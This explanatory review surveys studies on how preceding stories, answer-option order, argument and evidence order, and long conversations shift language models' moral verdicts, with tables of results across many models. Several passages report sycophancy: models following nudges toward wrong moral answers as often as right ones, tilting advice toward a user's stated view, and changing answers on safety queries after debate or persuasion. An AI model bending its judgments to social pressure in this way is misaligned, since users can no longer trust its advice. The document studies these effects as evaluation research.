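A third test used 250 long posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum. Shaw and colleagues stress that unpleasant stories raised the share of verdicts that everyone is at fault, for example from 0% to 7% with Gemma, but the full figures don't support a general rise in disapproval. Qwen became more lenient towards the poster, blaming them 49% of the time without a story, 22% after a neutral story and 12% after an unpleasant one.

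Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect for Gemma and Llama. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Larger models were not consistently steadier. Shaw and colleagues tried images, such as a landscape or a pile of rubbish, on two small models. The images had weaker effects than the stories, about one point at most in the unpleasant condition.

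One of Qwen's chains of reasoning suggests a cause. The model reasoned that the user's earlier experience might have put them in a bad mood, and used this to predict what they would do. The MoralChoice prompt encourages this inference because it contains a story about "you" followed by the question "Which of the following would you do?" Predicting that a tired and disgusted person is less likely to help isn't absurd. The Norm Bank results are harder to justify, because there the model judges someone else's act. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is partly a matter of opinion. They always placed a single story before the question, so the study can't show whether such effects build up over several turns.

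### Standards, precedents and distractions

A model should sometimes let earlier text affect its verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed morally relevant details in 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with each version in a fresh session. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose breaking the rule. The 132 people they surveyed shifted in the same direction, by 8 to 12 points. The unpleasant stories moved Shaw's models by 1 to 5 points on high-ambiguity scenarios from the same dataset. The studies used different models and scenarios, but the comparison suggests that relevant details move models more than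 irrelevant ones in hard cases.

Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models with firmer views shift less, and found that the size of the shift didn't depend on how often a model broke the rule in the original scenarios. This is weak evidence against a boundary effect, because it compares each model's average over many scenarios, which doesn't show how close the individual verdicts were to the boundary.

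Whether a verdict on Push should influence a verdict on Switch depends on where the Push verdict came from. If a hospital writes ten decided cases into a prompt, those verdicts define the standard it wants, and a model that ignores them fails at its task. If the model itself gave the earlier verdict, rereading it teaches the model nothing new about ethics. The model still has some reason to treat cases alike when they are alike in the respects that matter, as a court does with a precedent, but it could equally do so by revising the first verdict. An unrelated story, such as one about tangled hair, gives the model no reason to change its verdict.

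An experiment can tell these influences apart by varying the text before Switch while keeping its length about the same. A precedent should matter more when the cases are similar, so Push should shift the verdict on Switch more than an unrelated dilemma with the same verdict would. Any shift that a neutral story also causes is not due to precedent. If someone had put Push before a clear-cut dilemma for Llama 3.2 3B and found a drop of 20 points, they might have attributed the drop to Push, even though a story about hairdressing has the same effect.

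## Does the order of the answer options change the verdict?

Even when nothing comes before the case, a model's verdict can shift with the order or labels of the answer options. A shift caused by their order is called a response-order effect. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reports an extreme example from running published psychology studies on GPT-3.5. In a survey on moral foundations, the model called itself a political conservative in 99.6% of runs, but a liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the answer choices. Its moral ratings leaned to the right both times, so the order changed its stated politics but not the moral ratings that should go with them.

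*Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, tested whether twelve models chose the same action after the two options swapped places. The models' scores partly reflected a bias towards certain positions and options. They were also more consistent when one action was clearly right than in real dilemmas.

### The yes-no bias

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked people and models about the same dilemmas in two versions. "Yes" supported the act with the better overall outcome in one version and keeping to the moral rule in the other, so someone with a settled view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Most models leaned towards "no" in both, so their advice could reverse with the wording. Asking hundreds of times did not average out this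 bias. Rewording also shifted people's choices by about 12 percentage points, but people did not lean towards "no".

Huang accepts the finding but asks whether the models are biased towards the verdict itself, the word "no" or the last option. He took nineteen of the dilemmas word for word and adapted one more. He asked about each dilemma in four prompts, using either "approve" or "oppose" and giving the options as either "yes or no" or "no or yes". The table shows which verdict each bias would favour in each prompt.

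| Question | Options | A pull towards the word "no" favours | A pull towards the last option favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of the act? | yes or no | Rejecting the act | Rejecting the act |
| Do you approve of the act? | no or yes | Rejecting the act | Accepting the act |
| Do you oppose the act? | yes or no | Accepting the act | Accepting the act |
| Do you oppose the act? | no or yes | Accepting the act | Rejecting the act |

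Each pull favours acceptance in two of the four prompts and rejection in the other two, so averaging over all four cancels both pulls and leaves the model's stance. Comparing the rows gives the size of each pull. The next table reports the pulls on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). A consistent model scores 0 because it answers "yes" to exactly one question in each approve/oppose pair. The last two columns convert the scores into the share of "no" answers.

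| Model | Pull towards the last option | Pull towards the word "no" | "No" answers with "yes or no" | "No" answers with "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −0.53 | 93% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning first | −0.12 | −0.27 | 70% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | −0.10 | −0.11 | 61% | 51% |

The pull towards the word "no" and the pull towards the last option add up with "yes or no" and oppose each other with "no or yes". For Sonnet, switching to "no or yes" removes almost all of the apparent bias, although the pull towards "no" is still there. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models scored within 0.04 of zero even with "yes or no". The pull towards the last option is a recency effect, whereas people answering written surveys tend to prefer earlier options, which is called primacy.

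Repeating a single prompt would have missed most of this variation. For the models with few refusals, 82–92% of prompts got the same answer on every repeat, but for 15–50% of dilemmas, at least two equivalent wordings produced opposite majority verdicts.

A respondent with no view could honestly answer "no" to both "approve" and "oppose", so forced yes/no answers can't fully rule out that the models had no view. But when the models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of responses.

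### Is it the word or the verdict?

To separate the effect of the words "yes" and "no" from that of the verdict, Huang had the models answer with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and swapped which letter meant which. A model that leaned towards rejecting things should favour the rejecting answer whatever its letter. In the seven model configurations he first tested, the lean towards a particular verdict was close to zero, although Haiku's estimate was too imprecise to conclude much from. The order effect remained, and Haiku leaned towards the last option more with letters (−0.57) than with yes and no (−0.39).

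A later version of the work covers ten models in 23 configurations and complicates this result. When the options were labelled A and B, Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.26 without reasoning and 0.32 with a little reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini leaned the same way by 0.22 and 0.32 in the same two settings. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, leaned by 0.42, giving the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, where a consistent model would give it half the time. So some newer models lean towards a verdict, but it is the opposite of the "no" that started the debate.

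Huang then reran three configurations with the whole question reworded, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping one verb. Luna's affirmative lean fell from 0.42 to 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while its lean towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Haiku's overall yes-no bias grew from −0.74 to −0.94. The size of each bias therefore depends on how the researcher reverses the question, and for Luna the kind of bias does too. The claim that the bias reflects only order and wording fits the first set of models better than the second.

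### The formula

Huang summarises a format's effect on a verdict in one formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the answer accepts the act. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 50%.

θ (theta) is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 for rejecting the act to +1 for accepting it. Huang measures it separately, by having the model rate the act and its alternative on scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with different wordings and with either end of the scale as the "acceptable" one.

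m is the framing susceptibility, or how far the format pushes the stance, in the same units as θ. The ± sign is there because the same pull counts for the act in one version of the question and against it in the other. A negative m means a pull towards "no".

s measures how sharply the verdict follows the stance. Huang calls it moral decisiveness, though a *smaller* s means a more decisive model. It differs from the sampling temperature. In two open models, Huang estimated the temperature at about 1 while s was below 0.3, and reasoning roughly halved s without affecting the temperature.

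For Sonnet without reasoning, the m for option order is −0.13. The Claude models' values of s lie between 0.14 and 0.19, so this example uses 0.16. Suppose the model is exactly torn over a dilemma (θ = 0) and is asked "Do you approve?" With the options "yes or no", the probability of approval is σ((0 − 0.13)/0.16) = σ(−0.81), or 31%. With "no or yes", the sign of m reverses and the probability is σ(0.81), or 69%, so the more likely verdict changes even though the model's stance is the same.

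| Stance θ | Approval with "yes or no" | Approval with "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 89% |
| 0 | 31% | 69% |
| −0.2 | 11% | 39% |

The log-odds differ by 2 × 0.13/0.16, about 1.6, in every row, so as with the earlier exemplars, the same shift changes approval most near the boundary. A more decisive model, with a smaller s, is more sensitive to order at the boundary and less sensitive elsewhere. If s were 0.04, approval at θ = 0 would be 4% in one order and 96% in the other, while at θ = 0.5 it would be above 99.9% in both. A benchmark of easy cases could therefore show no response-order effect even in a model with a large m.

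The data can't determine the formula's m or s when nearly all of a model's answers are at 0% or 100%, which is a problem for Haiku without reasoning and for Gemini 3 Flash. The measured stance, θ, also varied across equivalent rating questions, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 in the leading models. Huang calls this a coherent moral scale, and it is coherent compared with a small open model, whose standard deviation was 0.40. But the variation is about as large as Sonnet's m, so rewording the rating question can shift the measured stance about as much as reordering the options shifts the verdict.

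### How a label can look like a value

A bias towards one option can also make a model appear to hold a set of moral values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study in which Takemoto gave models thousands of Moral Machine dilemmas, where a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Takemoto's prompts called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", but his software didn't spread the groups evenly between them. Choosing Case 1 counted as sparing the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas about numbers, and as sparing pets over humans in a similar share of those about species. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore appear to favour larger groups and to prefer pets to humans.

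Oh and Demberg rebuilt the 50,000 dilemmas with the groups evenly spread, and several apparent preferences disappeared. They then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. The table shows how often the answer changed, and the last row shows how often it stayed the same in all 16 versions of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
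| Double bars between sections | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Labels swapped, scenarios left in place | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels left in place | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Same answer in all 16 versions | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The double bars provide a rough noise floor, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and some answers would have changed anyway. Relative to that floor, swapping the scenarios had a modest effect on the largest model and a very large one on Mistral. Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral prefers a particular label. But if they counted which scenario the model chose, the figures better fit a preference for a particular position. Swapping the labels left both scenarios where they were and hardly changed the choice, while swapping the scenarios usually reversed it.

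They also conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. That goes further than the data, which show that the format often overrides whatever view the model has. Llama 3.1 70B still tended to save more lives and to choose humans over pets across the variants. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### "No or Yes" in the trolley cases

The trolley prompts in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, by Johannes Himmelreich, let us compare the effect of option order with the effects of other changes. The original prompt names the trolley problem without describing it, asks "Should I pull the lever?", and ends with "Answer only with Yes or No" and a request for the number of deaths. One variant reverses the options, another describes the scene, and a third asks whether the act is "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers in 100 runs of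 each prompt.

| Prompt | Switch: GPT-4o | Switch: GPT-4o mini | Switch: o3 | Push: GPT-4o mini | Push: o3-mini | Push: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 86 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 94 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Scene described | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
| "Morally permissible" | 99 | 100 | 97 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

Reversing the options shifted the "Yes" rate by at most 12 points, while the other changes shifted it by up to 86 points. When "Yes" was listed last instead of first, GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" less often and the Claude models answered it more often.

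The order of the options also changed how often the models refused to answer, which the "Yes" rates don't show. On Push, o3's refusals fell from 55% with the original prompt to 28% with "No or Yes", while its "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%. For o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "No" answers rose from 12% to 46%. A researcher who left out the refusals and compared only "Yes" with "No" would miss this effect.

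Himmelreich treats the variants as equivalent in meaning, but "should I" and "is it permissible" are different questions. An act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do, so GPT-4o mini could consistently answer that the push is permissible but advise against it. Its answers on Switch are harder to defend. It answered "Yes" even to a prompt that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its 100% result can't be taken as a verdict on pulling the lever.

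GPT-4o's result on the original Switch prompt was 14%, but the same version of the model had produced 30% on the same prompt nine days earlier. That gap is larger than any option-order effect in the table, so a researcher who tested one order in the first week and the other in the second could have mistaken it for an order effect.

### Verdict first or explanation first

The order of the verdict and its explanation can matter too. A model can draw on its explanation when giving a verdict only if the prompt asks for the explanation first.

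Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared asking for the verdict first with asking for the explanation first on 100 of their Reddit conflicts. The verdicts differed in 22.8% of cases across four models, ranging from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen 2.5. When nothing changed, the same models' verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. Verdicts of shared blame or no blame rose from 15.2% to 20.5% when the explanation came first, so writing out the reasons seems to have made the models less likely to blame one person.

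The comparison with 8.3% probably makes the effect look larger than it is. That figure comes from the full set of posts, where more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The 100 test posts were split equally among the four verdicts, including the two that change most easily, so the rate at which models disagree with themselves would probably have been higher on this sample. Models that reason at length before answering weren't much steadier, changing their verdicts in 19.4% of cases across the different prompt structures.

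### When averaging hides the problem

Researchers usually deal with response-order effects by showing the options in both orders and averaging the results, a form of counterbalancing. Wasson and colleagues show that this average can hide information about a model's judgments. They paired violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, and had five models choose the morally worse violation in each of the 21 pairs, in both orders. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. A consistent ranking of the principles requires this property, called transitivity.

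The test covered five models at six levels of severity, which gives 30 sets. In 26 of them, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking of the principles or which judgments broke transitivity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with three of its six sets unaffected. Because one pair close to 50:50 can change a whole ranking, these results show that the rankings are fragile, not that most judgments reversed.

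When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all six levels, four of the five models produced a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant lean towards the first or last option, but it doesn't show that the model's judgments in either order match the average.

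### What this implies for the order of cases

Huang gave each prompt in a fresh session, so his near-zero results for GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models don't show how those models would judge Switch after Push. People are sensitive to the order of cases, but the participants in Cheung and colleagues' study had no bias towards "no".

The answer format can still distort a test of case order. Suppose Push lowers a model's stance on Switch from 0.3 to 0.2, and m and s have the values in the worked example. Approval then falls from 74% to 61% with "yes or no", and from 94% to 89% with "no or yes". The same change in stance would look more than twice as large in the first format, so two researchers who each used a single format could disagree about the size of the effect without either making a mistake. A model like Haiku, which answers "no" to nearly everything when that word comes last, might show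 no case-order effect because its approval has little room to fall.

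## Does the order of arguments and evidence change the verdict?

The order of the answer options carries no information about a case, so any change it causes in the verdict is clearly an error. The order of arguments is harder to assess, because arguments are supposed to affect the verdict and a person may have a reason for raising one last. In the largest test, Tennant and colleagues simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on a moral dilemma.

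### One argument for and one against

The 200 dilemmas came from a published collection. Half were about everyday life, and half were about choices that an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for an act and one against it. In one dilemma, the user has a small budget for a charity event and asks whether to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops. Buying them would make the event possible but also support abusive working conditions.

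In the one-turn version, the user's first message contained the dilemma and both arguments. In the two-turn version, the first message contained the dilemma and one argument, the model replied, and the user then raised the other argument. Every conversation ended with "So what do I do?", and the model could answer freely. The researchers also varied whether the user stated an opinion, and whether the user later added a new fact or a remark about the weather. They ran the resulting 60 versions of each dilemma on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

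Because the replies were free text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how strongly each one recommended the act, on a nine-point scale from −1 to 1. A score of −1 means "absolutely do not", 0 means the advice depends on conditions, and 1 means "definitely do it". Advice to report a problem privately but not publicly, for example, scores 0.25. Two people checked a sample of 50 replies per model. Their scores matched Gemini's exactly 86% of the time and each other's 94% of the time. Gemini therefore seems fairly reliable as a judge, although it was also one of the models being tested.

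### A late argument counts for more in a turn of its own

Swapping the order of the two arguments switched the models' advice between recommending the act and advising against it in 13–22% of cases. Splitting the arguments across two turns instead of one switched it in 10–24%. On average, the models favoured whichever argument came last, but this recency effect was significant only when the arguments came in separate turns.

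The table gives these effects in log-odds, calculated across all versions of the dilemmas. The first two columns show how much more the advice favoured the act when the argument for it came last rather than first. The third shows how much more the advice favoured the act when the user had said "I think I should" rather than "I think I should not".

| Model | Argument for comes last, two turns | Argument for comes last, one turn | User favours the act |
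|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

A shift of 0.5 would raise the probability of a recommendation from 50% to 62%. The pooled figures probably understate the immediate effect, because they include conversations in which the user later added new facts. Right after the second argument, the gap between the two orders for the Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro was about 0.7 to 0.8 on everyday dilemmas and 1.1 to 1.3 on dilemmas about AI agents. For Claude, it was about 0.4 on both kinds of dilemma and not statistically significant.

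The effect was stronger for objections than for supporting arguments. Compared with the one-turn version, all four models became less favourable to the act when the argument against it came last in a turn of its own. When the argument for the act came last, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro became significantly more favourable. Nearly all of Claude's order effect therefore came from late objections. Claude also moved little towards acting in other parts of the experiment. When the user added a new reason to act in the dilemmas about AI agents, its score rose by only 0.15 points on average.

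The models' scores also depended on the content of whatever came last. A cheerful remark about the weather shifted the average score by less than 0.03 points, while a relevant new fact shifted it by up to 0.66. The unpleasant stories in the study by Shaw and colleagues had a larger effect on small models.

### How many of the flips are due to order?

Tennant and colleagues ran each version only once, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Answers can still vary under those settings, so nobody knows how often the advice would have flipped if the same version were run again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found flip rates of 4–13% for repeated prompts, but this is only a loose guide because they used other models and a different set of verdicts.

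Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped its advice most often, in 22.3% of cases, but a log-odds shift of 0.44 changes the probability of recommending the act by at most 11 percentage points. A general tendency to favour the last argument can therefore explain at most about half of the flips. The rest must go towards the first argument about as often as towards the last. Some of these could be chance, and others could be real effects that depend on the particular dilemma.

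A flip can also be a small change, since advice that moves from −0.25 (putting the act off) to 0.25 (doing part of it) counts the same as advice that moves from −1 to 1. The average recency effect is much better established than the flip rate, because chance alone would not push all four models in the same direction. But the statistical model assumes the order effect is equally large in every dilemma, which probably makes the result look more certain than 200 dilemmas can justify.

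### Could the last argument show what the user thinks?

A user who responds to advice with "but it would hurt my family" is probably not convinced by it, so the order of the arguments can be evidence about what the user wants. Tennant and colleagues mention this in a footnote, suggesting that the user might raise new considerations in later turns to persuade the model.

One of their published conversations shows why this reading is natural. A guest at an island resort asks Claude whether to expose the management's unethical practices, and mentions that they could just enjoy the holiday. The guest says only in the next message that the management exploits local people and destroys the environment. If the order were reversed, the model would read last that the guest could just enjoy the holiday, which sounds like a request for permission to do nothing. The facts would be the same either way,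 but a sensible friend might form a different impression of the guest.

Whether that impression should change the advice depends on the question. If someone asks whether to take a steady job or keep working as an artist, a sign of what they want is a good reason to lean that way. What they want has little bearing on whether sweatshop labour is wrong. Many of the dilemmas ask "Should I?", which mixes the two kinds of question, so a recency effect may be reasonable in some cases and a mistake in others.

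If the models read the last argument as a sign of the user's opinion, a model that ignores stated opinions should show little recency effect. Three models in the table fit this explanation, since argument order and the user's opinion affected them by similar amounts. Claude doesn't fit it, because its advice hardly changed with the user's opinion but shifted by 0.39 with the order. This comparison is imperfect because the user gave the opinion early in the conversation, so its influence may have faded by the end. On the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude also seemed to push back against users who opposed the act, though this was not statistically significant.

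In the resort conversation, Claude did draw conclusions from the sequence of messages. When the guest eventually claimed that armed guards would search all luggage and asked whether it was best to drop the matter, Claude replied that each round had "escalated constraints to justify inaction" and advised the guest to report the resort once safely home. So a model can treat the order of messages as evidence about the user's motives and use it to resist the user.

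When the three other models sided with the user, their verdicts shifted by an average of only 0.04 to 0.13 points on the two-point scale, although single cases shifted by up to 1.5. Their reasoning sometimes changed too. Another model, prompted to look for language that justified the user's view, flagged such language more often when the user had stated a view. In a dilemma about hiring a surrogate mother, for example, it flagged the assurance that the user could be ethical after signing the contract. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. The flagged language also appeared when the user had given no opinion, so part of it may just reflect a general tendency to reassure people.

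### Guilty or innocent, in either order

Evidence in a criminal case makes a cleaner test, because it doesn't come from a user who might be revealing a preference. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each version stated the charges, then presented one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, in either order. After reading both, the model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty"). In half of the trials, it also rated guilt after the first part.

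The design copies a human experiment from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), in which Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training gave 715 final ratings. The researchers ran 720 trials on each model to match. The table shows the average final rating.

| Judge | Rating after the first part? | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
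|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the effect was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Wojciechowski and colleagues found no sign that the legal professionals were less affected than lay people. Some earlier experiments on human judgments of guilt found instead that the first evidence had more influence.

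Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not affect the rating, just as the order of exemplars should not. Order could matter if it were treated as evidence itself, but Wojciechowski and colleagues object that this is an after-the-fact repair, because it doesn't predict when recency, primacy or neither will occur. Their objection is weaker for a conversation in which the user decides what to mention and when. In court, the order may be a tactic, since prosecutors sometimes hold evidence back to reveal it later. A judge who knew this would have a reason to discount late evidence, but the participants did the opposite.

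Chance is less of a problem here than in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues. The researchers ran every combination of case, order and procedure about 30 times, and the average ratings barely changed when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2. The study's weakness is that it used only six cases, too few to show how the effect varies across criminal trials. The raw averages in the table also partly reflect which cases the program happened to draw for each condition.

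### The effect of a verdict halfway through

In all three groups, the order effect was larger when the judge had to give a rating after the first part. For GPT-5.2, the difference grew from 0.23 points to 0.60. Similarly, Tennant and colleagues found that order mattered when the model had replied to one argument before reading the other. Wojciechowski and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that people also tend to show recency effects when they judge after each piece of evidence rather than once at the end.

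The halfway rating also affected people and models differently. After giving one, people moved further towards the evidence that came last. Their ratings fell by 0.54 points when the exonerating part was last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating part was last. GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's ratings rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part was last and hardly changed in the other order, a pattern between those of GPT-4o and people.

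Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may anchor on their own earlier answer. That could explain why GPT-4o's final ratings rose when the incriminating part came first, since its halfway rating was presumably high. But it doesn't explain why they also rose in the other order. If the model had just rated a defendant as probably innocent, anchoring on that answer should have lowered its final rating. Perhaps the extra question about guilt made guilt seem more likely. To test this, the researchers propose replacing the halfway rating with a question unrelated to guilt.

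These results are only a hint about what happens when models judge dilemmas in sequence. The order effects were largest in the conditions that included a verdict partway through, and a model that judges Push and then Switch also gives a verdict before the final one. But in those conditions both verdicts concerned the same case, whereas Push and Switch are different cases.

### A formula for recency

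*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes order effects with a single number, *a*, which can differ between models and between tasks. If *a* is 0, the effects of successive messages on the log-odds add up, so order makes no difference. If *a* is negative, each new message weakens the influence of earlier ones, so later messages count for more. If *a* is positive, earlier messages count for more. If two messages would shift the log-odds by d₁ and d₂ on their own, the final log-odds differ between the two orders by *a* × (d₁ − d₂).

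Suppose an argument for an act adds 1 to the log-odds that the model recommends it, the argument against subtracts 1, and *a* is −0.25, so the earlier argument keeps three-quarters of its weight. If the argument against comes last, the log-odds are 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and the model recommends the act with probability 44%. In the other order, the log-odds are +0.25 and the probability is 56%. Losing a quarter of the first argument's weight is therefore enough to reverse the likelier recommendation. The difference of 0.5 in log-odds is about what Tennant and colleagues found for separate turns.

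The formula implies that two equally strong messages on the same side produce no order effect, while messages on opposite sides produce a large one. Both experiments used messages on opposite sides, so their results probably overstate how much order matters in conversations where most considerations support the same side.

The models tested for that work all gave later information more weight, but the task was arithmetic. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* placed one piece of scientific evidence at four positions in a longer text and filled the rest with identical neutral material. Four of the seven model versions gave the evidence more weight when it came first. Claude Opus 5 and one other gave it less, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable difference. Language models therefore do not always favor later information. The neutral filler also solves a problem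 that Bessis and colleagues acknowledge in their own design, where reversing the evidence changes both its order and its distance from the question.

### Telling the model to be careful

Bessis and colleagues also tried three sets of instructions that might reduce the bias. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and the last to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

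The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, or about a fifth, and the other two instructions had no reliable effect on it. For GPT-5.2, the request to be ready with a justification increased the order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the other two instructions had no reliable effect. The order effect remained significant for both models under every instruction.

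These were weak treatments, however. The models could reply only with a number, so they couldn't write out their reasoning even when told to think carefully. The researchers deliberately avoided step-by-step reasoning because it could lead the model to form a judgment halfway through, which was what they were varying. Their results therefore don't show whether written reasoning would reduce the order effect. The models in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues did reason before they replied, and they still favoured the argument that came last.

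## Do moral verdicts drift over a long conversation?

Moral drift is a change in a model's stated moral views as a conversation grows longer. Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague who padded his expenses, and the model advises reporting him. Forty messages later the user asks again, and the model advises against it. Three things could have changed the verdict.

| Cause | What happened in between | Comparison that isolates it |
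|---|---|---|
| New reasons | The user mentioned that the colleague has repaid the money | The same conversation without that fact |
| Social pressure | The user kept insisting that the advice was wrong | The same conversation without the objections |
| Accumulated text | The user and the model discussed holiday plans | The same question in a fresh session |

Only new reasons justify a new verdict. In real conversations, an objection often combines a reason with social pressure, and models seem poor at telling the two apart on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compared nudges towards the right answer with nudges towards the wrong one, using 972,000 responses from nine models. On factual questions, the models followed nudges towards the right answer more often. On moral questions, they followed both kinds at nearly the same rate, and more capable models did no better.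 Step-by-step reasoning made them follow both kinds more often.

### Ten rounds of argument

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model the same question before and after it talked with another model for up to ten rounds. In the debate condition, the two models argued for opposite sides. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts or evoking empathy.

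The questions covered moral dilemmas and safety queries, requests that a model might refuse as harmful. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to let street artists perform without permits for amplified sound and projections. The table shows how often the models changed sides. The persuasion columns are for arguments based on facts and data.

| Model | Stated view, debate | Stated view, persuasion | Behaviour, debate | Behaviour, persuasion |
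|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the models disagreed, so these figures don't estimate how often a model changes its verdict on a typical dilemma. They kept 60 of the 600 dilemmas they generated, along with safety queries that one model answered and another refused. These questions probably include many on which each model is unsure, where a small push can change the answer.

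An unsure model can also change its answer by chance. The main comparisons don't include asking the question again without a conversation, or after a neutral conversation of the same length, so they don't show how much of the 54.7% is due to persuasion. Chance probably explains only part of it. On a separate set of political questions, GPT-5 changed its answer only 1.7% of the time after doing research, although its political views may be firmer than its verdicts on questions chosen for disagreement.

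Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the change in stated views came early, which suggests that accumulated text wasn't the main cause, since a steady effect of length would have kept growing.

Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, since a model that becomes more cautious after hearing about a danger may have learned something. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety queries, which made it better at convincing the other model that a request might be harmful. The headline figures combine these queries with the moral dilemmas, so they don't give a drift rate for dilemmas alone.

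*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a general shift from disagreement to friendliness when models talk to each other. Two models' verdicts could therefore converge during a debate partly because of this shift.

To measure behaviour, the researchers asked a model what it would do in a situation, or gave it tools and a task, and had another model judge which side the action supported. Behaviour changed more as the conversation grew longer, which is the experiment's best evidence for an effect of length, but each extra round also added persuasion. The measure is also coarse. In a published example about the street artists, the model planned to allow the performance with a noise limit, a cut-off time and several other conditions, and the judge counted this as support for the artists. A slightly stricter plan might have counted as opposition.

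### Reading without an opponent

Geng and colleagues also had models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, or do research on the web, before answering 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. Nobody tried to persuade the models directly. The models' stated views changed in 6.7% to 27.2% of cases after reading and 1.7% to 10.8% after research. Their behaviour changed in 9.1% to 25.6% of cases after reading and 8.1% to 24.7% after research.

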